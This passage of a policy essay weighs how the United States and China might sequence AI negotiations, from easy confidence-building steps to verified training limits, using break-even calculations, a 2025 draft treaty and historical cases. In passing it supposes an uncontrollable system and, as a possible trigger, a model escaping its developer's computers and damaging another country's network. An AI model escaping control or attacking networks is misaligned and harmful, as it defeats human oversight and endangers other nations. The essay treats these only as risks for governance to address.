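Suppose a direct attempt to negotiate development limits has a 10 per cent chance of success. Starting with easy steps would raise that to 25 per cent but take five years. Each year there is some risk, *c*, that the opportunity to act is lost for good, perhaps because a developer builds a system nobody can control, one country gains a decisive lead, or training needs so few chips that nobody can find a hidden run. The easy-first strategy then succeeds with probability 0.25 × (1 − *c*)⁵.

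| Yearly risk of closure | Direct attempt now | Five years of easy steps first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% | 15% |
| 17% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 8% |
| 30% | 10% | 4% |

The break-even is just under 17 per cent. If the easy steps took nine years, as in the median sequence above, it would fall to just under 10 per cent. If they took two and a half years, as the ozone talks did, it would rise to about 31 per cent. The time needed to negotiate the limits does not affect the comparison if it is the same under both strategies.

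All these numbers are illustrative, and people who favour different strategies mostly disagree about three of them. Those who think direct talks are hopeless would replace the 10 per cent with something like 1 per cent, which makes easy-first the better strategy unless the yearly risk exceeds 47 per cent. Those who doubt that easy agreements help with hard ones would reduce the 25 per cent, which looks high given the weak evidence for spillover and trust. If the easy steps raise the chance only to 15 per cent, the break-even yearly risk falls to about 8 per cent. The yearly risk is the most disputed number because it depends on when AI becomes dangerous and how well monitoring can keep up, and nobody can estimate it from past cases.

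The comparison also assumes that governments get only one attempt. Imagine 100 possible situations. In 10 of them a deal is attainable now, and in 15 more it becomes attainable only after five years of easy steps. With a yearly risk of 10 per cent, starting with the easy steps reaches a deal in 15 of the 100 situations. Trying for the deal at once, and turning to easy steps if that fails, reaches a deal in 19 of them. Waiting would be the better plan only if the failed attempt ruined about seven or more of the 15 later chances.

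A failed attempt could do some damage. In the Beijing experiment described earlier, groups that failed in one period seldom succeeded in the next. But the test-ban talks survived the collapse of 1960 and produced a treaty three years later. A quiet approach that fails should also do less harm than a public one, because neither leader has to explain the failure at home.

### The case for starting with limits

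The 2025 draft treaty is the most detailed proposal for limits on AI. It addresses low trust through verification, which does not depend on earlier friendship. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would keep its own means of checking the other. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, advanced Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Since better algorithms could defeat a limit on computation, the coalition would also ban some research and check compliance through intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

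A state that signed only to gain time would find it hard to leave. It would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. But a state determined to break out might refuse. The draft notes that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

Besides cheaper training, the draft gives three reasons not to wait, each a development that would be hard to undo. First, once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments must control everyone who has a copy, which is more intrusive than stopping the training. Second, chips spread to more places each year. Third, large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them once they grasp AI's military importance.

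Another common objection to talks on limits is that nobody knows what the treaty would say. Advocates of immediate talks reply that negotiators seldom know this at the start. In trade talks, governments begin with a shared aim and learn what the other side will accept as they bargain. The advocates say it is therefore too early to rule out agreement by China or the United States, because neither has yet been offered a full package with concessions it wants. On this view, a shared aim matters more than agreed details. The pandemic talks had no agreed aim and produced few firm commitments. The wish to avoid nuclear war, by contrast, supported a long series of treaties.

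The nuclear example also shows that countries can share an aim and still achieve little. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear materials in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union accepted the aim of preventing the use of nuclear weapons but rejected the terms, and the first limit on the superpowers' testing came seventeen years later. Advocates of talks on AI are right that an unfinished text is no reason to delay, but they have less of an answer to leaders who do not want the limit itself.

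Mediators in civil and ethnic conflicts also have to choose which issues to take up first, which is the subject of *Which Way Forward* (Weiss, 2008). According to the mediator Tammy Lenski in *Starting conflict resolution*, one reason to begin with the biggest issue is that once the parties settle it, the smaller ones may turn out to matter little or become easier to resolve. This fits the earlier point that a cap on training would force governments to agree on definitions and chip counts anyway.

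In 1993, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization instead began with limited Palestinian self-rule and left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders for later, with a deadline of 1999. In the meantime, bombings, an assassination and the growth of settlements strengthened opponents on both sides, and the leaders' summit on the postponed issues failed in July 2000. A full peace agreement may have been impossible anyway, but the delay gave its opponents seven years to organise.

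The Northern Ireland peace process shows the risk of demanding the hardest concession first. In 1995 the British government insisted that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) begin to disarm before its political allies could join the talks. The demand blocked progress, and the IRA ended its ceasefire in February 1996. A commission led by the former American senator George Mitchell had proposed that disarmament happen during the talks instead. The parties reached a settlement in April 1998, and the IRA finished disarming in 2005. However, Britain had made disarmament a condition for entering the talks rather than the first item on their agenda.

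The order of issues also favours some parties over others. The Program on Negotiation's *International Negotiations and Agenda Setting* treats sequence as a source of influence that even a weaker party can use. While the United States is ahead, a long discussion of terminology does it no harm. China may suspect that an early cap would freeze the American lead, and the United States may suspect that China would prefer to discuss a cap only after catching up. Anyone proposing to start with limits would therefore need to specify the level at which both countries stop.

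Some critics oppose limits at any stage. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that governments are investing so much in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. If they are right about its power, a secret breach would bring a large advantage, and monitors would have very little time to find it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a co-author of the draft treaty counters that a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goals would kill its owner too, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage. This would make leaders much less tempted to cheat, but only if they believe it. The speaker also guesses that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than industries that earlier treaties restricted, so domestic resistance would be much stronger.

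The draft concedes that neither government currently wants the agreement, which is the most practical objection to it. It also admits that a halt would give up the American lead and that inspections could expose secrets. Its hypothetical path to the treaty therefore begins with declarations, then adds notice of large training runs, and reaches talks on a binding ban only in the third stage, when the two governments would also test ways of checking how chips are used. The strongest case for limits thus includes easy steps too, and the draft sets no dates for them.

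### Designs that connect the steps

Governments can combine early cooperation with work on limits, and different combinations address different failures.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel tracks | Easy work uses up the time for hard work | A quarrel on one track can stop the other |
| Parallel action without bargaining | Neither side moves until the other does | Yields only what each side already wants |
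| Pressure, then modest mutual limits | The weaker side would rather catch up than negotiate | The stronger side may lose interest in limits |
| Agreed triggers | After a shock, governments start from nothing | Dispute over whether the event happened |
| Review dates | A first agreement becomes the last, or its limits go stale | The date passes and nothing happens |
| Early verification trials | Leaders want a limit that nobody can check | Trials can reveal secrets |

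With parallel tracks, one team works on the easy issues while another negotiates limits. Before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the United States to bring up the loss of control over AI and to begin discussing how to moderate the pace of development. It did not expect the meeting to produce a treaty, but thought it would be more foolish not to try. The 1972 naval agreement and SALT I show that two tracks can run at once when different officials handle them. The United States and China would have to agree to keep the incident channel open whatever happens in the talks on limits, because China has cut off contacts before to show displeasure.

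Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants no bargaining in the dialogue. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials would exchange warnings and testing methods when the safety gain is much larger than the capability gain. For example, Sheehan would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. The talks would show each side whether the other's officials understand a risk and have put serious work into it, so each would be less likely to assume that its rival is ignoring safety. Sheehan does not expect the talks to build trust in the other side's intentions.

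Parallel action is already happening to some extent. MacCarthy reports that the United States has restricted foreign access to its most capable models and that China is moving towards keeping its own best models closed, partly because each fears attacks by the other. Restricting access protects each government's own networks, but limiting training would slow its own progress and help a rival that did not stop, so the approach does not extend to training limits. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach might prove insufficient. It is a good way to begin talks, and because its aims are so modest, it is unlikely to persuade anyone that governments have solved the problem, but limits on training would still need separate negotiations.

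In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, Chris McGuire argues for starting with pressure, because Beijing will not accept or keep serious commitments while it thinks it can catch up. He puts the American lead at eight months and believes that much tighter export controls could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. In his view, China would then fear American AI enough to negotiate, and would find even modest constraints on the United States attractive. Meanwhile, a narrow dialogue on safety would build working relationships without touching export controls.

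This plan addresses the lack of a reason to bargain, which most easy-first proposals ignore. However, it depends on the United States accepting constraints when it is furthest ahead and least needs them, whereas the Soviet Union became more willing to limit its missiles as it approached parity. China might also respond by hiding more of its work. Time is another problem. McGuire writes that AI models are doubling in capability every four months. He doesn't say how he measures this, but on his figures a two-year campaign of pressure would cover six doublings.

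He also calls the 2024 pledge on nuclear launch decisions "likely a class of one", since he can think of no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up. The Shenzhen understanding on major military action seems to contradict him, but Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. If it covers only the decision to start a war, neither government has given up anything useful and his claim still holds.

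A trigger lets governments accept a limit before they think they need it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which training above a set amount of computation would require audits of the model, the developer's security and its management. A network of safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. A leader who doubts the danger would expect no pause, and so would expect to give up little by signing.

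The difficulty is agreeing on what triggers the pause. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the computation threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Tests of a model's abilities are also too unreliable to settle the matter. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but passing doesn't necessarily mean it can help a beginner make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to work backwards from evidence that would convince any politician, such as a controlled trial of whether beginners succeed with a model's help. Politicians would also find it hard to dismiss a model that escaped from its developer's computers and damaged another country's network.

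What happens if the parties disagree also matters. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. European governments used this clause in 2025, and the sanctions returned although Russia and China objected. Iran, Russia and China then denied that the sanctions had any legal force. An AI trigger could work the same way, with a short pause that begins automatically and ends early only if both governments agree. But nobody could make the United States or China obey a pause it had decided to reject.

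Review dates have a mixed record. In Seoul, ministers promised proposals for shared thresholds by the next summit, but none followed. The 1995 deadline for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty was more effective, because countries that wanted a complete test ban could withhold their support for the extension. A review of an AI agreement is therefore more likely to matter if something valuable expires on the review date.

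Reviews must also be frequent enough to keep up with algorithmic progress. The draft treaty schedules a conference every three years. At the rate of progress given above, a threshold left unchanged for three years would end up allowing the equivalent of 27 times as much training. To limit this, the draft lets its technical body adjust the thresholds between conferences, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise thresholds every couple of months, which would keep the increase between revisions to about 20 per cent.

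A limit with an end date might also be easier to negotiate. In Fearon's model, leaders hold out longer for good terms when a deal will last, so they should settle a one-year freeze faster than a permanent one. But they would have less to lose by cheating near the end of the freeze, which is a reason to make it renewable.

Verification trials belong early, but some plans leave them until last. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency in five phases, starting with tests of models and ending with trial inspections of data centres. If the phases ran one after another, nobody would learn whether inspections worked until governments already needed them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* urges an early start because many methods are still only ideas and some need steps that more money cannot speed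 up. It adds that good verification could prompt an agreement, as satellites did for SALT I.

Each government can do much of this work alone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated American programme on methods for checking treaties, so that the United States could still turn to a joint slowdown if both countries became convinced of the danger. Funding has been small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found little or no work on most of the specific problems in early 2025. It lists as exceptions $4.1 million in grants for secure hardware in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025. Even at the top of that range, the total is about 3 per cent of what the United States had spent on detecting nuclear tests by 1970, before allowing for inflation.

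### One possible sequence for AI

The following two-year plan combines these designs. The dates are illustrative.

| Months | Step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Test the incident channel with a surprise drill, and state publicly that it does not restrict development | Find out whether anyone answers, and avoid false reassurance |
| 1–3 | Appoint separate teams for safety exchanges and for limits | Stop the easy work from displacing the hard work |
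| 1–12 | Each government requires its own developers to report their largest training runs | Act without waiting for the other side |
| 3–12 | Inspectors from both countries practise at one data centre in a third country | Learn what a limit would require |
| 6–12 | Draft a one-year freeze at the size of the largest run so far, with a list of triggers | Have a text ready for a shock |
| 12 | Review: exchanges of testing methods end unless both sides renew them and publish their positions on the freeze | Give the deadline a consequence |
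| 13–24 | A three-month freeze with inspections, then a longer one if it works | Raise the stakes gradually |

The incident channel should not expire at the review, because it could prevent a war even if everything else failed. The small freeze comes before the long one because the work on starting small suggests that it may expose an exploiter while little is at stake.

Speed is the plan's main advantage over a longer series of easy steps. If the opportunity for an agreement has a 20 per cent chance of closing each year, two years of preparation is better than an immediate attempt as long as it raises the chance of success from 10 per cent to at least 16 per cent. Five years of preparation would have to raise it to at least 31 per cent.

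Of these steps, Washington is most likely to refuse the draft freeze, because Trump opposes strong regulation. Beijing might refuse the inspection exercise because it fears the exercise would help the United States enforce export controls. Neither refusal would stop the drills, the domestic reporting rules or each country's own research on inspection. Researchers from both countries could also write the freeze text unofficially, so that diplomats would have something to work from after a serious accident, as diplomats did in the summer after Chernobyl.
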